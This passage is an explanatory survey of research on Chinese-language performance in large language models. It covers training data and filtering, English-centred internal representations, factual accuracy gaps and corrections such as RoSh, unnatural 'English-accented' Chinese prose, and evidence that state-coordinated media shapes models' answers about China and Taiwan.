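Text in traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, is scarcer than text in simplified ones. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) mainly used a collection of about 2 billion tokens of Taiwanese news and articles. MAP-CC, a corpus built for a Chinese-centred model, has about 800 billion Chinese tokens. Software can convert most characters from one set to the other, but with some loss. For example, the simplified character 后 means both "empress"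 and "after", which have separate characters in the traditional set. Characters that differ between the two sets usually have different tokens, so a model might transfer some facts poorly from one set to the other, although the many shared characters should help.

### What cleaning removes

Web text needs heavy cleaning before training, and Chinese web text needs more than most. Zhang, Tang and colleagues built tokenizers from samples of Chinese text, so that frequent phrases became single tokens. They then used a model to sort these tokens into normal content and five kinds of "pollution", such as pornography and gambling. In Common Crawl's Chinese text, pollution was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026.

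The percentages cover only tokens of three or more Chinese characters, while most everyday Chinese words have one or two, and the phrases counted as polluted include "watch online" and the name of a popular video game. The last figure therefore does not mean that four in five Chinese pages are spam. The corpora can still be compared because the method was the same for all of them. OSCAR, a lightly processed corpus, had 83% pollution and mC4 had 25%, compared with 5.0% for HPLT 3.0, 3.4% for CulturaX and less than 1% for five corpora made specifically for Chinese.

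Human readers also found little spam in well-filtered text. When fluent speakers read random documents from HPLT 3.0, they judged 0 to 3% of the Chinese ones pornographic and 2 to 8% unnatural, for example because they were lists of search terms. They found leftover menus and cut-off sentences in 29 to 43% of the English documents, compared with 0 to 5% of the Chinese ones. These judgements vary between readers, and one annotator called 34% of the Czech texts unnatural while another called only 1% unnatural. Still, they are not evidence that filtered Chinese text is dirtier than filtered English text.

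However, filtering can also remove useful text. The strictest version of ChineseWebText, another Chinese corpus, reduces pollution from 2.35% to 0.50% by cutting the text from 1.42 TB to 600 GB, so most of the discarded text is not spam as the audit defined it. A list of examination graduates from a county history, full of names and dates, might easily get a low quality score and still be the only source for a rare fact. Choosing "trusted" websites, as was done for the CCI3 corpus, can also narrow the range of accounts and raise the share of state-coordinated media.

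Deduplication also reduces how often rare facts appear in the training text. If fifty websites copy an encyclopedia article, removing the copies reduces fifty mentions to one. In the previous version of HPLT, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages. After stricter deduplication, it did so in only seven. Developers can compensate by deliberately repeating good sources. The models with four English tokens per Chinese one were trained on Wikipedia and books several times, while 93.4% of the documents appeared only once.

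Some spam also ends up in the tokenizer. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers found that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography, gambling and scam sites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that such phrases are repeated on a Chinese news page in mC4, and that models given one of them tend to produce others. These phrases are unlikely to affect an essay on the Song dynasty, because such an essay wouldn't normally contain them.

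### Translated and model-written Chinese

Developers increasingly use machine-made text to fill gaps in training data for languages other than English. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba did this for 28 languages. The team used a Qwen model to translate English questions and answers and scientific material. For languages without a well-filtered web corpus, the model also rewrote web pages as summaries, lists of facts or encyclopedia-style prose. For Chinese, the team could rely on existing web text, keeping only documents that scored high for educational quality.

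Another experiment tested the effect of translated science and mathematics. Two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were trained on another 100 billion tokens, one on the usual web mixture and the other on the same mixture with half of it replaced by the translated material. In Chinese, the model trained on the translations scored higher on Global-MMLU (66.9%, against 65.9%) and on mathematical word problems (79.2%, against 71.2%). Its English score on the word problems was also higher (88.4%, against 82.0%), so the gap between English and Chinese narrowed by only 1.6 points.

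A model could learn more about the Ming court from translated history than from translated science, which says little about it, but the histories would cover the events that English writers found interesting. Translated text may also affect style. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* names its use in pretraining and post-training as a likely source of unnatural wording, because translations keep traces of the original language. Text that a model writes from its own knowledge adds another risk, since a date it invents can appear in the next model's training text many times in different wordings.

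### The cost in tokens

Some models no longer need many more tokens for Chinese than for English. Qwen2.5 uses almost the same number for a sentence in either language. Chinese characters themselves are not the cause of higher token counts. In *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026), the same Chinese corpus took 9.5% more tokens in pinyin with tone marks than in characters. A newer kind of tokenizer, used in *Motif 3* (2026), may give English an advantage again. It joins frequent sequences of several words into one token, which works particularly well for languages with spaces between words.

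Needing more tokens for the same text does not by itself seem to make a model less knowledgeable. In the experiment by Gaber and colleagues, Arabic in English tokens took about 30% more tokens than ordinary Arabic, so the model was trained on 23% fewer Arabic documents within the same budget. It still transferred more knowledge between the two languages than it did with ordinary Arabic. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not help, which suggests that pinyin would not connect Chinese with English either.

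### Experiments that change the language mix

*The Masked Advantage* found that languages with more text tend to have smaller proficiency gaps. These languages also tend to have better tokenizers, more post-training and more native speakers at the companies that build the models, so the correlation cannot show how much the text itself contributes. Measuring that requires training models that differ only in their data, which is so expensive that most researchers use very small models.

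*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) varied the proportions of English, Dutch and Chinese in the models' training text. When the models were tested without further training, the share of Chinese text accounted for 52% of the variation in Chinese scores, and the results for the other two languages were similar. After training on the test tasks, the figure fell to 14% for Chinese and 37% for English and Dutch. More Chinese text therefore improves a model's Chinese, but later training can hide or replace much of the effect. Even without further training, the language shares left nearly half of the variation unexplained. Other differences between the models, such as the order in which they were trained on the languages, may account for some of it.

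Training a model on a second language need not make it worse at the first. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), small models trained on both English and Spanish did about as well on English meaning and grammar as those trained only on English. Gaber and colleagues' 360-million-parameter models predicted English slightly better when they were also trained on Arabic. Such comparisons have to keep the amount of English constant. *Double Trouble* (2026), which includes Chinese among eight languages, gives both the English-only and bilingual models 1,500 training steps of English, and gives the bilingual model another 1,500 in the second language.

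The small-model experiments in Chinese mostly tested general language ability, and the experiments with planted facts did not include Chinese. None of these experiments involved writing an essay. The closest evidence on Chinese culture still comes from the adapted Llama model, which gained hardly any knowledge from additional Chinese text.

It is uncertain whether the results carry over to the largest models. Increasing model size from 360 million to 7 billion weights raised the value of a foreign mention more than sixfold, and some earlier studies found that knowledge gaps between languages shrink as models grow. Gaber and colleagues reply that a larger model learns every fact better in both languages, which can narrow a gap in accuracy without more knowledge transferring between them. Users can't easily distinguish better learning from more transfer when both languages have enough text.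 The difference matters for an event that only one language covers well, because a larger model that learns each language separately would still know little about the event in the other.

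## How English shapes Chinese output inside the model

A model that has learned a fact from English text may still fail to state it in Chinese, or may do so in Chinese that follows English patterns. This is partly because the intermediate layers of models trained mostly on English often favour English words, even when the answer comes out in Chinese. In the most useful comparison on simple facts, the performance of the two China-built models dropped far less in Chinese than that of most of the others. The only detailed measurements of prose come from small models released in 2024.

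### English words in the middle layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 to 95 of them in the models compared below. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix U, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and these scores determine what it writes next. A method called the logit lens applies this final step early. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) gives the formula:

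scores at layer ℓ = U × h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ. The scores roughly estimate what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Researchers can convert them into probabilities, add up the probabilities of the words that express a given meaning in each language, and track which language has the higher total at each layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the method to Meta's Llama 2. When the model translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, its last layer ranked 花 first, but its middle layers ranked the English word "flower" first. The paper describes three phases: the early layers show no recognisable answer, the English word leads in the middle layers, and the target-language word overtakes it only near the end.

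In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found the same order, English before the target language, for words that carry much of the meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also changed the hidden states with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push the output in a chosen direction. Vectors computed from English text worked better than those computed from the language the model was reading and writing. The steering results are stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because they show what changes the output.

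The logit lens can describe a hidden state only in tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a state that represents a flower in no particular language might still come out as "flower" if most of the vocabulary is English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cites recent findings that the middle layers use a largely language-independent space. Whether that space is English or language-independent makes little practical difference to someone asking in Chinese, because the model still has to turn an internal representation shaped mostly by English text into Chinese words at the end.

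### What happens in Chinese-built models

There is little evidence on models from Chinese companies. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens on Alibaba's Qwen-3 and two other models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Qwen-3's layers produced many Chinese tokens, but on a science test in English it shifted to English at an earlier layer than the other two. The tasks were in English and Japanese, so they do not show which language dominates inside Qwen-3 when it writes Chinese. The study also could not count Chinese and Japanese tokens separately, because the two languages share many characters.

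Chinese plays a bigger role in written reasoning. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), models solved school mathematics problems in 11 languages while reasoning in an assigned language. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B did at least as well when reasoning in Chinese as in English. A Qwen-based model from the Japanese company ELYZA solved 63.6% of the Chinese problems when reasoning in English and 82.0% when reasoning in Chinese. On the English problems, it solved 61.6% when reasoning in English and 73.6% when reasoning in Chinese. The paper treats good results in a language as a sign that the pretraining text contained a lot of it. But a model's written reasoning may not match what happens in its layers.

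*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* examines the layers of a Chinese-built model, R1-Qwen-32B. The model's hidden states were more similar to those for English in languages with plenty of text than in rarer languages. The paper interprets this as convergence on an English-centred path. But every comparison was with English, so the result would be the same if the languages converged on a shared neutral space.

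### Following one fact through the model

Suppose a user asks in Chinese where 利玛窦 (Li Madou) was born. This is the Chinese name of Matteo Ricci, the Italian Jesuit who settled in Beijing in 1601. He was born in Macerata, which is 马切拉塔 in Chinese. If the model learned this mostly from English text, it has to do three things:

1. Connect the characters 利玛窦 with the person English documents call Matteo Ricci.
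2. Retrieve his place of birth.
3. Write the answer in Chinese characters.

If the first step fails, the model has nothing to look up, or looks up the wrong person. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 experiments in which Yihong Liu and co-workers made answers more consistent between languages by putting the subject's English name into the prompt. That should help only if the name was causing some of the inconsistency.

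Recognition is harder when the text mentions the subject only in passing, as essays often do. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares direct questions with questions set in a short scene. For example, a direct question might be what a country's official language is, while the scene version might be which language someone travelling there on business should use on the forms. Across 1,742 facts and nine models, accuracy was generally lower with the scene in all five languages, including Chinese. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but size made less difference for Qwen.

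When the second step fails, the model answers in good Chinese but names the wrong town. When the third fails, it may write "Macerata" in Latin letters or choose the wrong characters. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of error in OLMo-2, an open model trained mostly on English. For languages written in the Latin script, OLMo-2 often gave the right answer but in English, while for languages in other scripts it more often answered in the right language with the wrong fact. The most common failure overall was incoherent output, such as random numbers or a mixture of languages.

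They also traced one Chinese question through the model's layers. In the later layers, the correct answer ranked high in English but remained very low in Chinese. In this case, the model had retrieved the fact but failed to put it into Chinese. One example does not show how common this failure is, and the errors in non-Latin scripts suggest that retrieval often fails too.

### How much accuracy models lose in Chinese

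That study's dataset, also called PolyFact, contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each written as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages, including Chinese. The facts include where someone died or who designed a building. The test uses 2,039 of them and counts the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer.

OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, scored 75.6% in English and 28.0% in Chinese. Guessing gives 25%, and always choosing the option most often correct elsewhere in the dataset gives 29%, so the model showed almost no usable knowledge in Chinese. Qwen-2.5 of the same size scored 68.6% in English and 48.6% in Chinese. Translation errors are too rare to explain gaps of 20 points or more. A review found faults in 3.9% of the translated test questions, and von Rad and colleagues repaired or removed most of the faulty ones.

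Both models lose much less accuracy in Chinese on general exam questions. On Global-MMLU, OLMo-2 scored 66% in English and 45% in Chinese, and Qwen-2.5 scored 78% and 71%. Poor reading of Chinese therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Names are a likely cause, as they were in the biographies of foreign leaders. The facts in PolyFact depend heavily on names, which are also common in historical writing, while exam questions often give the model more context.

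SWORD, the test of true and false statements by Park and colleagues, covered Korean and Japanese but not Chinese. In Korean, Llama-3.1-8B accepted most of the false statements, but it also accepted 88% of the true ones, compared with 80% in English. The model tended to answer "true" in Korean whatever the statement, a problem that affects any such comparison between languages.

Qwen3-14B, by contrast, tended to reject Korean statements whether they were true or false. Without extended reasoning, it accepted only 22% of true statements and rejected 77% of false ones with a random subject. A test with only false statements would have made its Korean look better than its English, where it rejected 64%. The largest gap that Park and colleagues highlight, 28 points between German and Korean in Llama, also comes from false statements alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no comparable drop in Korean or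 Japanese, but it had also generated the test sentences.

Ahmad and colleagues avoid this bias by ranking claims according to how much more likely a model is to answer "TRUE" than "FALSE". They tested eight models on 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages including Chinese. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column shows the effect of RoSh, a correction to the hidden states explained below.

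| Model | English | Chinese | Chinese with RoSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.659 | 0.702 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.762 | 0.845 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.787 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.820 | 0.854 |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.793 | 0.819 |

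Every model did worse in Chinese than in English. The gap is 0.023 for Qwen-32B and 0.020 for DeepSeek-67B, the two China-built models, and averages 0.095 for the other six. Size does not explain the difference, since Llama-70B, the largest model, has a gap of 0.059. Two models are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that training on a lot of Chinese text makes facts easier to retrieve in Chinese.

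The claims are much simpler than those in a history essay. Nearly three quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. Ahmad and colleagues describe part of the set as the kind of claim that news fact-checkers handle, but all 1,500 come from 18 fixed templates. DeepSeek first scored 0.501 in Chinese, the level of guessing, because a faulty tokenizer had deleted every Chinese character and left the prompts empty. Its score rose to 0.855 after the researchers fixed the fault.

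### Facts the model holds but does not state

A model can score low because it lacks the information or because the information does not reach the output. Ahmad and colleagues distinguished these cases with linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each number in a hidden state by a weight and add up the results. They trained the probes to tell true claims from false ones on half of the claims, then tested them on the other half.

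In English, the probes scored 0.935 and the models' own answers scored 0.870. In the other seven languages, the averages were 0.910 and 0.823. In all eight languages, on average, the hidden states contained much more information about which claims were true than the answers showed. Of the average gap between English and the other languages, 0.026 came from weaker information in the hidden states and 0.021 from losing more of it between the hidden states and the output. The probes were trained on claims from the same templates as the test claims, so they may partly have learned which kinds of pairing tend to be true.

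RoSh tests whether the second part can be recovered without retraining. In a simplified example, each hidden state has two numbers, and the output step reads only the first. True and false claims differ in the first number in English but in the second in Chinese, so the output step misses the difference in Chinese even though the information is there. Rotating the Chinese hidden states by 90 degrees would move the difference into the first number, where the output step can read it.

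In a real model, RoSh makes such a turn in thousands of dimensions, at up to three layers:

corrected h = (h − μ_Chinese) × R + μ_English

The two μ are the average hidden states for the same 750 claims in Chinese and in English. Subtracting one and adding the other moves the Chinese hidden states to where the English ones lie. R is the rotation, or more precisely the distance-preserving matrix, that brings each Chinese claim as close as possible to its English counterpart:

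minimise ‖A × R − B‖, subject to Rᵀ × R = I

A and B contain the Chinese and English hidden states with their averages subtracted, one claim per row. A standard matrix calculation gives the solution directly. The correction keeps all distances and is reversible, so it cannot add facts or remove distracting information. Any gain must therefore come from information already in the hidden states.

The average score across all models and the seven languages rose from 0.820 to 0.853. It fell to 0.621 when the researchers matched each claim with the wrong English claim before fitting the rotation, and to 0.658 when they used a random rotation. The gain therefore depends on matching claims correctly between languages.

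The study's main result is that RoSh closes 75% of the language gap. For Chinese, the averages in the table show the gap shrinking by only about a third, from 0.077 to 0.051. Gemma-9B improved a lot, Mistral-24B barely improved, and Gemma-27B became slightly worse. Some Chinese errors clearly occur because the model fails to express information it has. The rest could come from weaker information in the Chinese hidden states or from a mismatch too complicated for a rotation to correct.

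### Training and steering for consistency

Von Rad and colleagues tried to improve access to facts through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high reward. OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 answered each training question in all 12 languages, Chinese among them, and received one reward for the set:

reward = correct answers − 0.5 × answers that match no option + 1 if all 12 are correct

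The algorithm compared eight such sets for each fact, pooling the languages. A fact that the model gets right in English but wrong in Chinese strongly affects training, while a fact it always gets right in every language has no effect. The written answers in the table come from KLAR, a separate set of facts without answer options.

| Test | English, before | English, after | Chinese, before | Chinese, after |
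|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, multiple choice | 75.6% | 76.3% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| OLMo-2, written answers | 62.9% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 68.6% | 73.4% | 48.6% | 52.0% |

Von Rad and colleagues stress that the weakest languages gained most in relative terms, and OLMo-2's written Chinese answers improved by more than half. But English improved too, and the gap between the two languages in percentage points grew in two of the three rows. Most of the gain in written answers came from fewer incoherent ones, so it is weaker evidence that the model had gained access to hidden facts. In the Chinese example traced through the layers, the Chinese form of the answer did overtake the English one after training.

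When Von Rad and colleagues first continued pretraining on talks translated into several languages, Qwen-2.5's Chinese score on PolyFact fell from 48.6% to 42.8%. After reinforcement learning, the number of neurons in OLMo-2 that responded mainly to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number that responded mainly to Chinese rose from 86 to 102. The researchers did not switch any of these neurons off, so the counts do not show that the change caused the better answers.

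A model's answers can differ between languages without being wrong, because some questions have more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with two passports. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Google's Gemma 3 12B answer such questions in English as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, but did not test Chinese. Adding steering vectors to the hidden states brought the answers closer to those given in the target language in eight of nine comparisons, but needed careful tuning. Telling the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture also worked in eight of nine and was the best method overall. The model could evidently already give those answers, but the English prompt had led it to give others.

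### Chinese prose with an English accent

A model can get the facts right and still write Chinese that no native writer would produce. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* measures this by comparing models' descriptions with Wikipedia's own. Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters described 3,722 subjects, all popular on the English, Chinese and French Wikipedias, in each of the three languages.

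For vocabulary, they calculated how often each word occurs in the human texts (P) and in the model's texts (Q), then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M), where M = ½ × (P + Q)

KL(P, M) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / M(w))

M is the average of the two distributions, and the sum runs over all words w. The result is zero if both sides use every word equally often, and it reaches its maximum if they share no words. Two separate samples of human writing also differ, and that difference is the baseline for each language.

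For sentence structure, a program turns each sentence into a dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. In "the teacher announced a contest", both "teacher" and "contest" depend on "announced". Each word starts with its part of speech as a label. In two further rounds, the label also takes in the labels of neighbouring words in the tree. The similarity K of two sentences is the number of matching labels over all three rounds, adjusted to lie between 0 and 1. The score for a whole collection is then:

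divergence = average K(human, human) + average K(model, model) − 2 × average K(human, model)

The score is low when a model's sentences resemble human sentences as much as sentences within each group resemble one another. In both halves of the table, a lower score means more natural sentences.

| Writer | Vocabulary, English | Vocabulary, Chinese | Structure, English | Structure, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
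| Humans | 23.1 | 25.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 30.4 | 41.0 | 22.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3 | 37.1 | 13.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | 23.3 | 39.0 | 13.6 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0 | 36.9 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 16.8 | 10.3 |

The models' vocabulary scores were 0.2 to 7.3 points above the human baseline in English and 7.4 to 15.1 points above it in Chinese, so even the best Chinese result was slightly further from human writing than the worst English one. The grammar scheme analyses the two languages in different detail, and the researchers warn against comparing sentence-structure scores between them. The last three models scored closer to humans on sentence structure in Chinese than in English, but this does not mean their Chinese grammar was more natural.

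A better sign of English influence is the use of particular patterns. The researchers counted three of them per 40,000 word sequences in native English, native Chinese and Llama-3.1's Chinese:

| Pattern | Native English | Native Chinese | Llama-3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by "and" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Passive with a pronoun ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

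Llama-3.1 used all three patterns at least five times as often as native Chinese writers did, though less often than English writers. Its Chinese sentences were also closer in structure to human English than to human Chinese. Each pattern is correct Chinese when used once, so only the repetition distinguishes the text from native writing. People found it difficult to judge single texts, so there were no human ratings to check the scores against.

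English-centred layers and translated training text are both possible causes of the accent. The study did not look inside the models, but two of its results are relevant. The models wrote less natural Chinese when the instructions were in English, even though the requested output was the same. The Qwen models were also among the least natural in Chinese, although they probably had the most Chinese training text. Qwen2-7B scored 80% on CMMLU, the exam on Chinese subjects, compared with 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, so its better knowledge of China did not make its prose more natural. The researchers suspect that Qwen's training on model-written text is the reason.

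The reference texts may also have put Qwen at a disadvantage. The researchers converted the traditional characters on Chinese Wikipedia to simplified ones but kept the regional vocabulary of contributors outside the mainland, so a model could be scored as less natural for using different words. All six models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how natural today's best models sound.

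### Training a model to write more natural Chinese

The same researchers tried a remedy on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, in Chinese only. They took Chinese essays and answers from existing collections and had a model translate each into English and back. This gave them pairs of texts with much the same content, one original and one with traces of English. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that makes the preferred text of each pair more probable relative to the other.

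Before training, Llama-3.1 ended an essay about a ping-pong contest with a literal translation of "the winner was announced", a passive that sounds stiff in Chinese. After training, it ended the essay with the fastest player winning the championship.

The measured improvements were mostly small. In short answers, Llama-3.1's divergence in sentence structure fell from 12.2 to 9.4. In essays, it fell from 12.6 to 11.8 at best, and divergence in vocabulary hardly changed, from 34.9 to 34.6. The scores vary by up to 5% between random samples, so the change in vocabulary could be due to chance. CMMLU scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

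This training would be harder to use for history writing than for school essays. The researchers warn that on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge, it might alter what the model has learned and lead it to make up more facts.

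## State media and accounts of modern Chinese history

Both English and Chinese text can influence what a model writes in Chinese. The Chinese government scripts or selects part of what mainland newspapers print about politics, and some of this state-coordinated media ends up in training data. American models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and there is good evidence that this material is one of the reasons. There is much less evidence about its effect on accounts of history, because most tests cover political leaders, institutions or territorial disputes.

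### State-coordinated text in the training data

The most complete evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Its six studies trace this influence from a public training corpus to the answers of commercial models.

The researchers began with two collections of known origin: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping Thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX by counting every sequence of five words:

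similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b list how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. The score is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two documents of equal length reach that score when they share about a fifth of their sequences, which rarely happens by chance.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that name Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The keywords included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so the overlap probably extends to writing about twentieth-century history. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

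The matches outnumbered copied Wikipedia text by 12 to 1 when the researchers searched for both in the same way. They outnumber the documents from Chinese Wikipedia itself by about 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because it sets text copied anywhere on the web against the pages of a single site.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested what the companies' models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced the rest almost word for word. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The models' training data therefore probably included this text. The percentages don't show how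 much of it was included, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often, and models memorise repeated text best.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether having this text in a training corpus changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and a third on CulturaX documents without state-coordinated text. All versions then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

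If the text had no effect, the model with extra training would win half of these comparisons. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% with questions in Chinese. The other two sets also raised the figure, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text both answered that it is. The one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

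The causal argument rests mostly on this experiment, because it is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text. It also helps explain why the prompt language matters, since the effect was strongest in simplified Chinese and carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it.

The proportion of scripted news was unrealistic, however. During this stage, the model was trained on nothing else, and models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last. In CulturaX, only about one Chinese document in 61 matched state-coordinated media. The experiment also measures how often an answer becomes more favourable, not by how much. It only adds text, whereas censorship also removes critical writing from the web, which could shift a model's answers too.

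### Audits of commercial models

For commercial models, the researchers could compare only the answers. In November 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in English and Chinese. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5's Chinese answers were not more positive about everything.

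LLM judges then compared answers from four models. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company. For several models, Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

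The result held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests in Chinese from WildChat, half were for text to use in school essays or work tasks, so the slant could easily end up in a student's essay.

These audits cannot separate the effect of state-coordinated media from other possible causes. Chinese authors may write more warmly about their own country without state direction, and post-training may work differently in the two languages. The lean towards Russia and North Korea is more consistent with the influence of official media than with ordinary patriotism, but it does not prove that influence.

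### Other countries and newer models

If state control of the press causes the lean, the lean should also appear outside China. Waight and colleagues tested 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments and leaders, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in the local language tended to favour its government, compared with the answers in English. This trend did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom are not more positive in general.

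This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much people write online in their language. The comparison makes it less likely that the Chinese result is unique to China, but it can't show which texts caused it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that media control best explains all six together. That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models is unknown because nobody outside the companies can train the same model without the state-coordinated text.

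Because the original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the audit on China and the comparison of countries with newer models, and published the results on a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom correlated at −0.89 with favourable answers in the local language. The newer models completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones. But they completed more ordinary web phrases too, so the increase does not mean that their training data contains a larger share of state media.

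The rerun also compared nine newer models with one another in each language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and some of its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". A model can therefore show little difference between languages because it strongly favours China in both.

### Questions about Taiwan

Questions about Taiwan's status are closer to modern history, since the answers depend on accounts of what happened after 1945. In February 2026, Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten such questions in traditional Chinese and in English (*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). An answer passed if it acknowledged that Taiwan governs itself and avoided a list of phrases associated with Beijing's position. The table shows how many answers passed for 11 of the models.

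| Model | Developer's country | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 6 | 8 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 10 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
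| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten American models did worse in Chinese, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not in the table. Their failed Chinese answers referred to Beijing's perspective more often than the English ones did. This fits the findings on state media, but each gap amounts to only one or two questions. Ko tested the larger gaps with McNemar's test:

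χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions a model passed only in Chinese, and c is the number it passed only in English. For GPT-4o, b is 0 and c is 2, so χ² is 2, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Only DeepSeek Chat, with b = 4 and c = 0, reached the usual 5% threshold. But the formula is a poor approximation with only four differing answers, and an exact calculation gives 12.5%. Ko also counts 15 of the 17 models as inconsistent between languages, but three of those 15 had identical results in both, so the count should be 12.

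The scoring also reflects a position. An answer fails if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle", so a model could fail for using that phrase to report Beijing's view accurately.

Three of the six China-built models did worse in English than in Chinese, two of them by a single question. Ko tentatively attributes this to propaganda aimed at foreign readers. A simpler explanation is that traditional characters lead models to draw on text from Taiwan, but Ko did not test simplified characters. Ko leaves questions about events, such as what happened in Taiwan in 1947, to later research.

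### Two scripts and English

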